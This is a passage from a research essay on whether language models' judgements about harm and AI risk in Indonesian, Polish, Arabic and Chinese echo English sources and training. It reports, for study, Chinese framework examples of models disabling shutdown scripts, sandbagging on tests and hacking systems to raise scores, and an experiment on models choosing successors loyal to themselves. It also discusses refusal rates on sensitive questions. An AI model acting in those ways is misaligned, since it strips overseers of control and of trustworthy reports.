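This matters when researchers survey Indonesians in English to save on translation. Suppose 70% of Indonesians call an act wrong in Indonesian, but only 60% do in English. With English speakers at 30% and the model at 40%, the model's position between the two groups falls from 0.75 to (60 − 40) / (60 − 30) = 0.67, although the model has not changed. If answering in English shifted Indonesians' answers the other way, the echo would look stronger than it is. The same error can arise in the English group if many of its members learned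 English as adults.

Li and colleagues see a possible parallel in their models, which were more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. They tested only English and Chinese, so they can't tell whether Chinese itself caused the leniency or whether any language other than English would have had the same effect.

Each group should therefore answer in its first language. Online panels may still recruit mostly people who read a lot of English, and their views could be closer to those of English speakers than their neighbours' views are. Researchers could check for this by asking respondents how often they use English. They could also ask a separate group of bilinguals to each answer a random half of the questions in Indonesian and the rest in English, which would show how much the language alone changes people's answers to those questions.

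## Testing what a model treats as harmful in another language

"Is this harmful?" is hard to translate because the English word has a broad meaning. A fall can harm a person, a rumour can harm a career, and a factory can harm a river. AI developers use "harmful" even more broadly, for categories of content that include hate speech, sexual content and misinformation. If a model's answers about harm differ from those of Polish speakers, they may disagree about the act itself, or the translation may have changed the meaning of the question.

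### What "harm" covers

Wierzbicka (2006), in *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality*, argued that English can't serve as a neutral language for comparing moral ideas. By this account, about sixty concepts, including *good*, *bad*, *do* and *want*, have a word in every language, but "morality" does not, so researchers should define words like "morality" using the shared concepts before comparing cultures.

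*The Grammar of Violence* (Levisen, 2018) compares Wierzbicka's analysis of "violence" with the analysis of *nasilie*, the usual Russian translation. Both words are used to condemn people who do bad things to others. "Violence" implies that these people act because they feel something very bad, and that their victims may be physically injured. *Nasilie* implies that the victims don't want what is happening and can't stop it, but the attackers may be calm. English speakers can therefore say that violence erupted in the streets, but Russian speakers can't use *nasilie* this way.

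Levisen adds that Danes tend to count smacking a child as *vold*, while English speakers don't typically call it violence. In Bislama, a creole spoken in Vanuatu, *faetem* describes hitting someone without condemning it. Campaigners there now use *vaelens*, borrowed from English, so if a model treats *vaelens* as harmful, its output may reflect an idea that some speakers have adopted.

Polish divides "harm" between two words, *szkoda* and *krzywda*. *Szkoda* is damage or loss that can often be compensated. *Krzywda* is a wrong that leaves a lasting wound, and no single English word expresses it, according to the journal editorial *Między szkodą a krzywdą* ("Between *szkoda* and *krzywda*"). The philosopher Robert Piłat gives the example of a doctor who amputates a leg, which causes *szkoda* but not *krzywda*. The editorial also describes a case from Albert Camus, in which a family goes to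 the cinema and leaves a half-paralysed old woman at home alone. She suffers *krzywda*, although she loses no property and isn't injured. A model could reasonably give different answers about this family depending on which Polish word the tester used.

English translations hide the distinction between *krzywda* and other kinds of harm. Article 448 of the Polish Civil Code lets courts award money for *krzywda*, which the English abstract of *Krzywda i jej zadośćuczynienie w prawie cywilnym* translates as "harm suffered". Polish also has no word like "hurt", according to Wierzbicka's *A culturally salient Polish emotion*.

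*Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* reports that Americans distinguish typically immoral behaviour from typically uncultured behaviour much more sharply than Mandarin speakers distinguish the corresponding *bu daode* and *bu wenming*. In *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, British, Spanish and Chinese participants rated people who broke rules of civility about equally uncivil, but the Chinese participants judged them more immoral. A question about dropping litter may therefore concern morality when asked in Mandarin and manners when asked in English.

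People could still share an idea that some of them have no word for. *Understanding souls* (Shweder, 2013), a commentary on Wierzbicka's method, notes that most researchers in comparative ethics, including Shweder, assume that moral obligation is a universal concept. Wierzbicka had already answered this kind of objection in 2006, arguing that the burden of proof is on whoever claims that people have a concept they have no word for.

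Testers can avoid much of this dispute by asking about specific acts in several wordings. In Indonesian, *berbahaya* is closest to "dangerous", *merugikan* to "causing loss" and *menyakiti* to "hurting". A false rumour about a shopkeeper is clearly *merugikan*, but few people would call it *berbahaya*. Testers could also use a plainer question made up only of words that Wierzbicka considers universal, such as "If someone does this, can something bad happen to someone else because of it?" The amputation would count as harmful by this test, so testers should also ask whether doing it is bad.

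### How training sets a model's idea of harm

Many developers begin to shape a model's idea of harm before training starts, by removing pages from the pretraining data that a toxicity classifier or a list of offensive words flags. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that classifiers transferred from one language to another can flag harmless dialect and miss local slang. A filter that deleted every Indonesian page containing *anjing* ("dog", and also an insult) would remove both quarrels and advice on pet care. The model would have fewer native examples of when the word is an insult, which could reduce the advantage that Velasco and Roque found for native text in recognizing toxic Indonesian.

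In post-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and then train it on preferences. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose the raters are Americans who prefer a refusal whenever a user asks how to discipline a child physically. The model learns to treat the subject as harmful, and may do so in Indonesian too, even if no Indonesian has rated an answer. Studies of open models generally find that they represent refusal in similar ways across languages.

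Some developers add safety examples in other languages, but many of these were first written in English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) sorted the datasets it collected for Hausa, Swahili and French by the type of harm they cover. It counted examples as native only if people had written them in the language or collected them from sources in that language. "Adapted" examples are translations rewritten to suit local readers.

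| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

Companies may have private safety data that would fill some of these gaps. Without such data, a model must learn what counts as self-harm in Hausa from its pretraining text or from other languages. French has far more text than Swahili, but its safety data include no native examples of misinformation, while Swahili's include some from posts about elections. The amount of text in a language is therefore an unreliable guide to which harms its safety data cover.

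### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Post-training is the main rival to translated text as an explanation for English-like judgements of harm. To separate the two, researchers can put the same Indonesian questions to a base model, which has had only pretraining, and to its post-trained version. They then compare the positions of the two models, where 0 again means agreement with native speakers and 1 means agreement with English speakers:

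post-training shift = position of post-trained model − position of base model

Suppose the base model's position is 0.15 and the post-trained model's is 0.60. The shift is 0.45, so most of the echo appeared during post-training. If the base model's position is instead 0.55, the shift is 0.05, and most of the echo was there before post-training. It could have come from translated text, cross-lingual transfer from English, or a toxicity filter that removed native writing. Comparing the two models doesn't show which, because all three affect the base model.

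A base model continues a text and may not answer a question. The base model and its post-trained version should therefore both get a few completed examples and then the same unfinished text, such as an Indonesian description of an act followed by "Most people here would call this". The researchers can then compare the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word. They also need to correct each position for guessing, since the base model may guess more often.

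A stronger experiment would post-train two copies of one base model, one on safety data with English labels and the other on safety data with labels from Indonesian speakers. If the first copy reached a position of 0.60 and the second stayed at 0.20, the labels would explain the difference, provided that the prompts and the amount of training were the same. Repeating this with a base model trained on native text and another trained on translations would show whether the effects of the labels and the pretraining text add up. For example, translated pretraining text might matter only in cases the safety data don't cover.

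### Sensitive questions in Arabic, Persian and Turkish

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compares models at different stages of training, but uses survey questions about values instead of harm labels. It tests 26 models on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. The human data consist of 1.53 million responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions concern subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality.

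The models answered in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. Some prompts told a model to imagine being Algerian, for example, and others asked how an average Algerian would respond. A third kind mentioned no nationality. The team scored each answer by its distance from the country's average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − people's average| / range of the scale

If Algerians average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2.2, the score is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6.

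Switching from English to the local language lowered the score by an average of 0.050, or 0.15 points on a four-point scale. Nearly every model did worse, including those built for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues caution that the models may simply understand these languages less well. The study also has no scores for agreement with English speakers, so the drop isn't evidence that the models were giving English speakers' answers.

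The way the models refused also depended on the prompt. These are the shares of the 29 sensitive questions that they refused:

| Prompt | In English | In the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine being a person from the country | 24.1% | 16.2% |
| Predict an average person's answer | 17.6% | 16.4% |

When the models played a local person, they refused about a third less often in the local language than in English. According to the paper's text, refusals rose when the models predicted an average person's answer, but the table shows a slight fall. Zahraei and colleagues think this uneven pattern is to be expected if most safety data are in English.

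The most complete comparison of training stages covers OLMo 3 32B, an open model. All these figures come from English prompts that told the model to imagine it was from the country.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After training on example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

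Zahraei and colleagues emphasize that refusals nearly quadrupled from the second stage to the fourth, while the score did not fall. But the base model already refused 20.5% of the questions. It had received no post-training, so many of these "refusals" were probably failures to give a number.

The scores rose after post-training, perhaps partly because the model learned to use the answer scale. They should have fallen if post-training had replaced local values with American ones. But the prompts were in English and told the model to play a local person, so the result doesn't show how post-training affects the answers the model gives in Arabic when it isn't playing a role.

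When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities it gave the possible answers. On the sensitive questions, these implied answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers models actually gave. They call this an "alignment veto", because the model has a fairly accurate picture of local opinion but safety training stops the model from expressing it.

The gap is small, and the models refused a different mix of questions from those they answered, so opinion on the refused questions may simply be easier to predict. Human reviewers found that 27% of a sample of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, but removing likely errors of this kind slightly widened the gap. The gap in the average score disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

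There is good reason not to treat a refusal as a moral judgement, because a model that refuses to discuss homosexuality in Arabic may know quite well what most Jordanians think about it. The models answered readily on gender equality, but they were often wrong. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would correct these errors. If they are right, a lack of native text could be part of the cause, and translated text could be filling the gap.

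### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, studied the effect of a written safety instruction on groups of AI agents, without changing the models' training. Each simulation put ten characters, all played by a language model, in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. Between none and all of the characters received an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse coercion and protect vulnerable people. Fukui measured how badly each group behaved with an index:

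pathology = *z*(private thoughts) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective speech)

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a group's share of such messages lies above or below the average.

In 150 simulations, giving the instruction to more characters lowered the index in English by 1.84 standard deviations and raised it in Japanese by 0.77. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire". In a further 1,174 simulations across 16 languages, the instruction worked as intended in eight languages and had no effect or made the index worse in the other eight. Fukui suggests that the difference is related to how far a society accepts hierarchy, but the correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.064).

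The index is a rough measure of harm. Fukui used keyword lists to identify sexual and protective content, so a character who names a sexual act to object to it may raise the index. A character who privately worries about the coercion also raises it. The Japanese backfire did not appear in all three model families that Fukui tested, so it can't be a general property of Japanese text.

The paper also contradicts itself about the instruction, stating in one passage that it was in English in every condition and in another that it was translated. If it was in English, the Japanese simulations mixed two languages and the English ones did not, which might explain some of the difference. The study gives developers a reason to test safety instructions in every language they support, but it provides almost no evidence about where a model's idea of harm comes from.

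### Native and translated toxicity labels

Developers who lack native toxicity data often translate English examples and keep the English labels, but translation can make a label wrong. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) looked for toxic words in machine translations of English sentences that contained none. In six languages, including Indonesian and Yoruba, more than 2% of the translations contained such words, although the rate was below 1% in most others. Some of these detections may be errors caused by the word lists, which could flag *anjing*, an Indonesian word for "dog" that is also used as an insult, in a sentence about a pet.

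Even when a safety prompt is translated faithfully, its "harmful" label can make little sense to local readers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives examples of prompts that depend on facts about the United States, including one in Bengali that asks for an American politician's Social Security number. Readers in Bangladesh may not know that Americans treat this number as sensitive, so they may see nothing wrong with the request. Better translation software would probably not solve this problem, since translation quality had only a modest effect on safety results in the study.

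Translated examples may also differ from anything people write in the language. *ToxiFrench* (2025) criticizes a French dataset that people had adapted from English. The dataset includes a message telling Barack Obama to stop blocking access to monuments. The message uses *arrêtez*, the polite form of "stop", where French people online would write *arrête*, and is about American politics. A classifier could learn every such example and still fail to recognize how French people insult their own politicians. However, this argument is based on examples, not on a measurement of how much worse such a classifier would be.

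Labels from native speakers also have problems, because speakers of a language disagree. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) used volunteers from public-sector organizations to choose good translations of toxic posts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. The volunteers applied strict standards, and university students more comfortable with slang did not always agree with their choices. Replacing American raters with Singaporean civil servants would make the labels local, but they might still differ from the judgments of the people who write the posts.

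Researchers could compare English and Indonesian speakers' judgments of harm by having Indonesian speakers label translated sentences without seeing the English labels. Suppose they start with 1,000 sentences and discard 100 because the translation changed their meaning. Indonesian readers disagree with the English label on 126 of the remaining 900, or 14%. If two separate groups of Indonesian readers disagree with each other on 6%, the remaining difference of roughly 8 percentage points could reflect a difference between English and Indonesian speakers. The researchers could then train one classifier on each set of labels and test both on posts originally written in Indonesian.

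### Shared and local standards of harm

Some standards of harm should arguably be the same in every language. Inuwa-Dutse (2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic products in Hausa, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Toxic products are as dangerous to Hausa speakers as to English speakers, so evaluators can call this a failure without surveying local values.

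Local opinion can also be a bad guide to harm. If most people surveyed in a country think it is acceptable for a husband to hit his wife, a model that agrees with them will give dangerous advice to a woman whose husband hits her. A position of 0 would then describe the model's values accurately but be a poor target for training.

A standard written in English can miss local harms. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks translated from English keep the categories of their source. It instead uses 25 types of harm specific to each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws. A translated benchmark might test a Kenyan model on Social Security numbers but leave out mobile payment fraud, which many more Kenyans are likely to encounter. An English standard can also be too strict, for example when a classifier flags friendly dialect as abuse.

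People may also agree that harm is wrong and disagree about what causes it. Western psychologists wrote stories about "impure" acts that they considered harmless, to study why people condemned them anyway. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* points out that such acts don't look harmless to everyone. Some Brahmins in India, for instance, believe an impure act after a death can condemn the dead person to purgatory. They would think a rule against causing harm forbids the act, while the psychologists would not. A test should therefore include questions about who would suffer and how, as well as whether the act is harmful.

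Shared standards are easiest to justify for severe harms such as poisoning and suicide, but applying even these standards takes local knowledge. A model can't respond well to a suicidal Hausa speaker if it doesn't recognize the expressions that Hausa speakers use to hint at suicide. English examples can teach it how to respond once it recognizes the danger, but it probably needs native Hausa examples to recognize these expressions, and the Hausa datasets lack them.

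Testers can score shared and local standards of harm separately. The Aya Red-teaming dataset, which people wrote directly in eight languages, labels each harmful prompt as "global" or "local". A model should recognize the harm in global prompts equally well in every language. For local prompts, testers should compare the model's answers with those of local speakers, and should also include harmless sentences that use the same slang as the harmful ones. Domestic violence would probably be labelled global even in a country where many people accept it. A developer who applies a shared standard there should expect the model to disagree with local opinion, and should not try to train it to agree.

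## Tracing where a model's non-English ideas about AI risk come from

People can judge from experience whether a slap or a false rumour is harmful, but almost nobody has experienced an AI system escaping human control. Ideas about that risk come mostly from reading, and much of that material was first written in English, so models' output about AI risk in other languages is likely to reflect English ideas. But Chinese scientists and officials now write about the subject too, so a model's warnings about AI in Chinese may come from English ideas, Chinese ones, or Chinese versions of English ones.

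### A vocabulary coined in English

English speakers coined many of the basic terms used to discuss AI risk. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. An "existential risk" is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and far surpass human intelligence.

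Chinese writers use translations of English terms about AI risk. "Alignment" is *duiqi* (对齐), "to line up", which is also the word for aligning text on a page. The Chinese standards committee TC260 uses it in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), along with a literal translation of "recursive self-improvement". One of the usual terms for "intelligence explosion" is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some of the translation is deliberate, and *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) mentions several projects that share English writing on AI safety with Chinese readers, including one called Babel Translation.

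A translated term is only weak evidence of a translated idea. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences uses the Chinese term for "superintelligence" in Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation in the *People's Daily*. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng describes a superintelligence as a life-like entity with its own consciousness, which people hope will be "superaltruistic". The best-known English arguments about AI risk don't depend on the machine being conscious, because a system with no inner life could still pursue a dangerous goal. A model that brings up consciousness whenever it is asked about superintelligence in Chinese may therefore have learned to do so from writers like Zeng, even though the word came from English.

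Text can also draw on English sources without containing an obvious loanword. For example, *shikong* (失控), "to lose control", is an ordinary Chinese word that can describe a skidding car, but a text that uses it about AI could still be a summary of an American blog post.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and loss of control, and AI security means protecting systems from attackers. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that *anquan* blurs this distinction and can also cover the control of politically sensitive content. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), the political scientist Jeff Ding says it is sometimes unclear which meaning the word has in policy documents and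 industry papers.

The English rendering of *anquan* depends heavily on the translator, as TC260's framework shows. Its official English title uses "safety", but the committee's English name uses "Cybersecurity" for a term containing the same word. The Chinese text also lists *guojia anquan*, "national security", among the things that AI can endanger.

In December 2024, major Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that some Western researchers were too hopeful in seeing the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree on catastrophic risks. A Chinese standard from the same year lists 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Ten of the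 17 companies that signed the pledge had helped draft the standard.

Colville disagrees with Sheehan and Singer more about emphasis than about facts. Sheehan and Singer studied an earlier version of TC260's non-binding framework, and they accept that political content has driven China's binding rules. Chinese training text probably contains many examples of both uses of *anquan*. A model that answers a question about AI *anquan* by discussing political content may have learned the Chinese word correctly, while one that discusses only rogue AI may be applying the meaning of the English word.

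Languages differ in whether they have separate words for safety and security. Swahili *usalama* covers both, as *anquan* does, while Indonesian uses *keselamatan* for safety and *keamanan* for security. Arabic also has two words, *salama* (safety) and *amn* (security). Both appear in Sacks (2026), *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), a *Financial Times* column in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. The column uses *salama* for AI safety and *amn* when it quotes China's minister of state security on threats to the country's political security. The minister presumably wrote *anquan*. The column therefore presents Arabic readers, and any model trained on it, with two separate ideas where the Chinese has one word.

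As with "harm", it is safer to ask about specific events. Testers could ask Chinese speakers and a model whether each of the following is an AI *anquan* problem, and ask English speakers whether it is an AI safety problem:

- An AI system keeps running after its operator tells it to stop.
- Hackers steal a company's AI model.
- A chatbot gives an answer that the government forbids.

If most Chinese speakers accept all three, but most English speakers and the model, when answering in Chinese, accept only the first, the model's answer is an echo of English usage. The survey of speakers has to come first because the two groups' real answers might be closer than their dictionaries suggest.

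### Translations, reports and independent arguments

A Chinese or Arabic text about AI risk can be a translation, a report of what someone said in English, or an independent argument. The column in *Al Bayan* is a translation of one that Samm Sacks, an American researcher, wrote for the *Financial Times*, and the Arabic follows her argument throughout.

Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) reproduces a report from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that summarizes a story by the American outlet Axios. In the story, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity within this decade. A Chinese journalist presumably chose what to include and wrote the sentences, so most of the text would count as native Chinese text, even though its main claims came from an English source.

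Peng and Zeng's conversation contains an independent argument, because Zeng gives reasons for his own view. That view may still draw heavily on English books and papers, as most scientists' views on AI do.

Only the first kind is translated text. If a developer removed every translation from a Chinese corpus, the *Global Times* item and its warning would remain. The model could also learn the same warning from the Axios story through cross-lingual transfer. Removing translations would therefore probably change a model's ideas about AI risk less than the amount of English influence in the corpus suggests.

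Some texts are hard to classify as translated or native. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), Zhang (2026) interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect. Miailhe attributes the 20% figure to leading AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If Miailhe answered in English, the answers are translated text and the questions are native, even though there may be no English version of the interview. It is better to classify such a page passage by passage.

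An idea that came from abroad can also become a domestic one. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers now genuinely believe climate change is serious, and that they will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority too, rather than a foreign demand. If they do, a model that gives their view of AI risk would not be echoing English speakers.

### What Chinese official texts borrow

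In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). One sentence reads almost like a summary of English writing on AI safety. In it, Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that this could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China researcher Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

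Most of the essay is about subjects other than this warning, which comes at the end of a passage on cross-border risks, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then discusses the gap between rich and poor countries, and criticizes unnamed countries for restricting exports, forming exclusive clubs and treating too much of AI as a matter of national security. The remedies Qing Yuan proposes include computing power and training for the Global South, and each country's right to choose how to govern AI. Qing Yuan asks for AI to remain under human control, but not for slower development.

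These political arguments are much more typical of Chinese foreign policy than of American writing on AI safety, but they are not purely local. In an argument about the Global South, Qing Yuan shows how unequal AI development is by citing statistics from the World Bank, an international organization that works mainly in English. One of these statistics is that a few developed countries have 87% of large models.

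The resemblance to English writing doesn't show that Qing Yuan read any, because Chinese discussion of the subject was already several years old. In 2023, local governments in China called for research on aligning advanced AI with human intentions, and a state-backed industry alliance announced a "deep alignment" project, according to Sixth Tone. In its 2025 framework, TC260 discussed loss of human control and suggested circuit breakers for extreme situations. By late 2026, a Chinese writer could have learned the whole argument from Chinese sources, in which case an English idea would have reached the essay through text originally written in Chinese.

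The latest framework is a similar mixture. TC260 drafted it under the guidance of China's internet regulator and published it on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* released"). One box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and broke into outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to "industry reports" and names no company, but they closely resemble incidents that Western researchers and developers have described in English. Sacks writes that another Chinese report from the same month, on the risks of advanced AI, could at first glance pass for an American or European memo.

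Other parts of the framework reflect China's own position. TC260's list of *anquan* risks includes the possible loss of chips and software to foreign export controls. TC260 also criticizes closed models because outsiders can't inspect or adjust their safety mechanisms, a natural complaint in a country whose developers release many open models. It calls promoting AI innovation and development the first priority.

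Official texts are also a poor guide to what most Chinese speakers think. Many people in China find warnings about an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western, according to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in *The Straits Times*. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (*The Straits Times*, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that the government's more immediate worry is people using AI to tear society apart. Neither article is a survey, and both describe China to readers of English.

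A model's warnings in Chinese about human extinction could therefore match the position in *Qiushi* but not the views of most of its Chinese users. Testers have to decide in advance whether to compare the model with officials, AI researchers or the general public, since the same warning might count as an echo in one comparison but not in another.

### News studies that sampled only English

Two large studies seem to offer the missing international comparison. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos analysed 42,853 news articles about AI from 27 countries in Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. They used GPT-4o to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI and sorted these into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones.

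The sample includes only articles published in English and found with English keywords, so it reflects what English-language outlets in those countries wrote, often for educated, international or expatriate readers. In a country where most people read the news in another language, these articles could easily give a misleading picture of what they read about AI.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's second study, compared news coverage of AI risk in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The team preferred English-language outlets, partly because its members speak English. Indian and Israeli outlets devoted a much smaller share of their articles to socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four countries did. So news about AI risk varies between countries even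 when the language is the same. The studies contain no articles in Hindi or Hebrew, so they can't show whether newspapers in those languages follow English ones.

### Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

The source of this text matters more if models learn a lot from it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how the model acts. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly English web text, and varied only the text about AI.

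For one model, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. These made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and the team replaced them with repeats of other documents. It trained two other models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of their training data. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems in difficult situations did what their developers would want, and in the other set they did not.

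The models then answered questions about what an AI assistant would do. In one question, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based questions.

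| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect, including on questions that the synthetic documents did not cover. The misaligned examples made a small difference on one set of questions and none on the other. The team measured uncertainty across prompt wordings, not repeated training runs, so the small difference could be due to chance in training.

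Some of the effect survived post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with misaligned examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so training on more examples of misaligned AI did not cause lasting harm in this experiment.

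Text about AI can therefore influence a model's behaviour even when it makes up a small part of the corpus. But Tice and colleagues trained and tested their models in English, so their results don't show whether Chinese text about AI would change a model's behaviour in Chinese, or whether the English text would have the same effect in both languages. They also measured the models' choices rather than their opinions, and a model could describe AI risk much as *Qiushi* does while still behaving like a computer in an American film.

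Researchers could find out by adapting the continued-pretraining experiment proposed earlier, which would compare native, translated and unrelated articles. They would replace the articles about AI with aligned examples in Chinese. Testing the models in both Chinese and English would also show how far the effect carries over between the languages. This need not be very expensive, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added aligned examples only in the last tenth of training.

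### Auditing the documents

Neither the news studies nor Tice and colleagues measured what share of the text on AI risk is translated. An audit could estimate that share for one language, such as Chinese, by comparing documents on AI risk with similar documents on another subject.

1. Draw a large random sample of documents that mention AI, and have Chinese speakers pick out those that discuss its risks. Searching for *duiqi* or *zhineng baofa* would be quicker, but it would favour texts with translated vocabulary and so inflate the translated share.
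2. Merge copies. Eleven days after Qing Yuan's essay came out, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") repeated its section on challenges, including the warning about human survival. Counting both pages would count one text twice. It is still worth recording the number of copies, because a model may see all of them.
3. Choose a comparison subject, such as electric-car safety, and match its documents to the first set by website, year, length and genre. Without this step, a high share could simply mean that Chinese technology sites translate a lot of news on every subject.
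4. Look for an English original of each document. Credits and foreign authors' names are the best clues. Searchers can also translate distinctive sentences into English and look them up, or use document matching.
5. Have a bilingual reader check each match and work out which version came first. China Daily published its English version of Peng and Zeng's conversation about a month after the Chinese one, so a matching program alone could mistake the Chinese original for a translation.
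6. Sort the remaining documents into reports of English-language claims and apparently independent arguments. Two people should do this separately, because the boundary is a matter of judgement.

Suppose an audit of 400 documents on each subject gives these invented results:

| | AI risk | Electric-car safety |
|---|---|---|
| Translation with an English original found | 88 (22%) | 48 (12%) |
| Report of English-language claims | 140 (35%) | 72 (18%) |
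| Apparently independent argument | 172 (43%) | 280 (70%) |

The translated share is 10 percentage points higher for AI risk than for electric cars, with a sampling error of about 5 points either way. Reports add more English influence than translations do. Together, translations and reports make up 57% of the documents on AI risk and 30% of those on electric cars.

The 22% is a lower bound for the translated share in the sample, because a failed search doesn't prove that a document is native. The original may be behind a paywall, as *Financial Times* columns often are, or its publisher may have deleted it. An interview may never have had a written English version. A text could also have been translated from English into Japanese and then from Japanese into Chinese. If the reader had correctly identified the original in each pair, at least about 18% of the corpus's documents on AI risk would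 be translations from English, allowing for sampling error.

The search could miss more translations on one subject than on the other, however, so the difference between the two subjects' shares is not a lower bound. The researchers can check this by hiding the credits on some known translations and seeing how many of the originals the search finds. If it finds 80% of the originals on AI risk, the corrected share rises from 22% to 22 / 0.8 = 27.5%. If it finds only half of those on electric cars, that share rises from 12% to 12 / 0.5 = 24%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.5. Even the corrected shares would be too low if credited translations are easier to trace than uncredited ones.

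To connect the audited corpus to a model's answers, researchers could ask the model open questions in Chinese about AI risk and list the specific claims it makes, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe or the need for computing power in the Global South. For each claim, they would look for the earliest dated source in either language and check whether the audited documents that repeat it are mostly translations, reports or independent arguments. If a claim appears in many reports and few translations, removing the translations from the corpus would probably not remove the claim from the model's answers.

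## Choosing data and training methods for culturally grounded alignment

Culturally grounded alignment means training a model so that its values and judgements in a language reflect those of the people who speak it. People disagree about how far this should go, and a developer who finds that a model's Indonesian answers resemble English ones still has to decide whose judgements the model should give. That choice affects what data to pay for. A model meant to answer as Indonesians do needs to learn from Indonesian judgements, while one meant to apply the same rules everywhere can rely more on translated examples. So far, the best evidence is for adding native text, although most of it concerns local knowledge rather than morality.

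### Whose values should a model hold?

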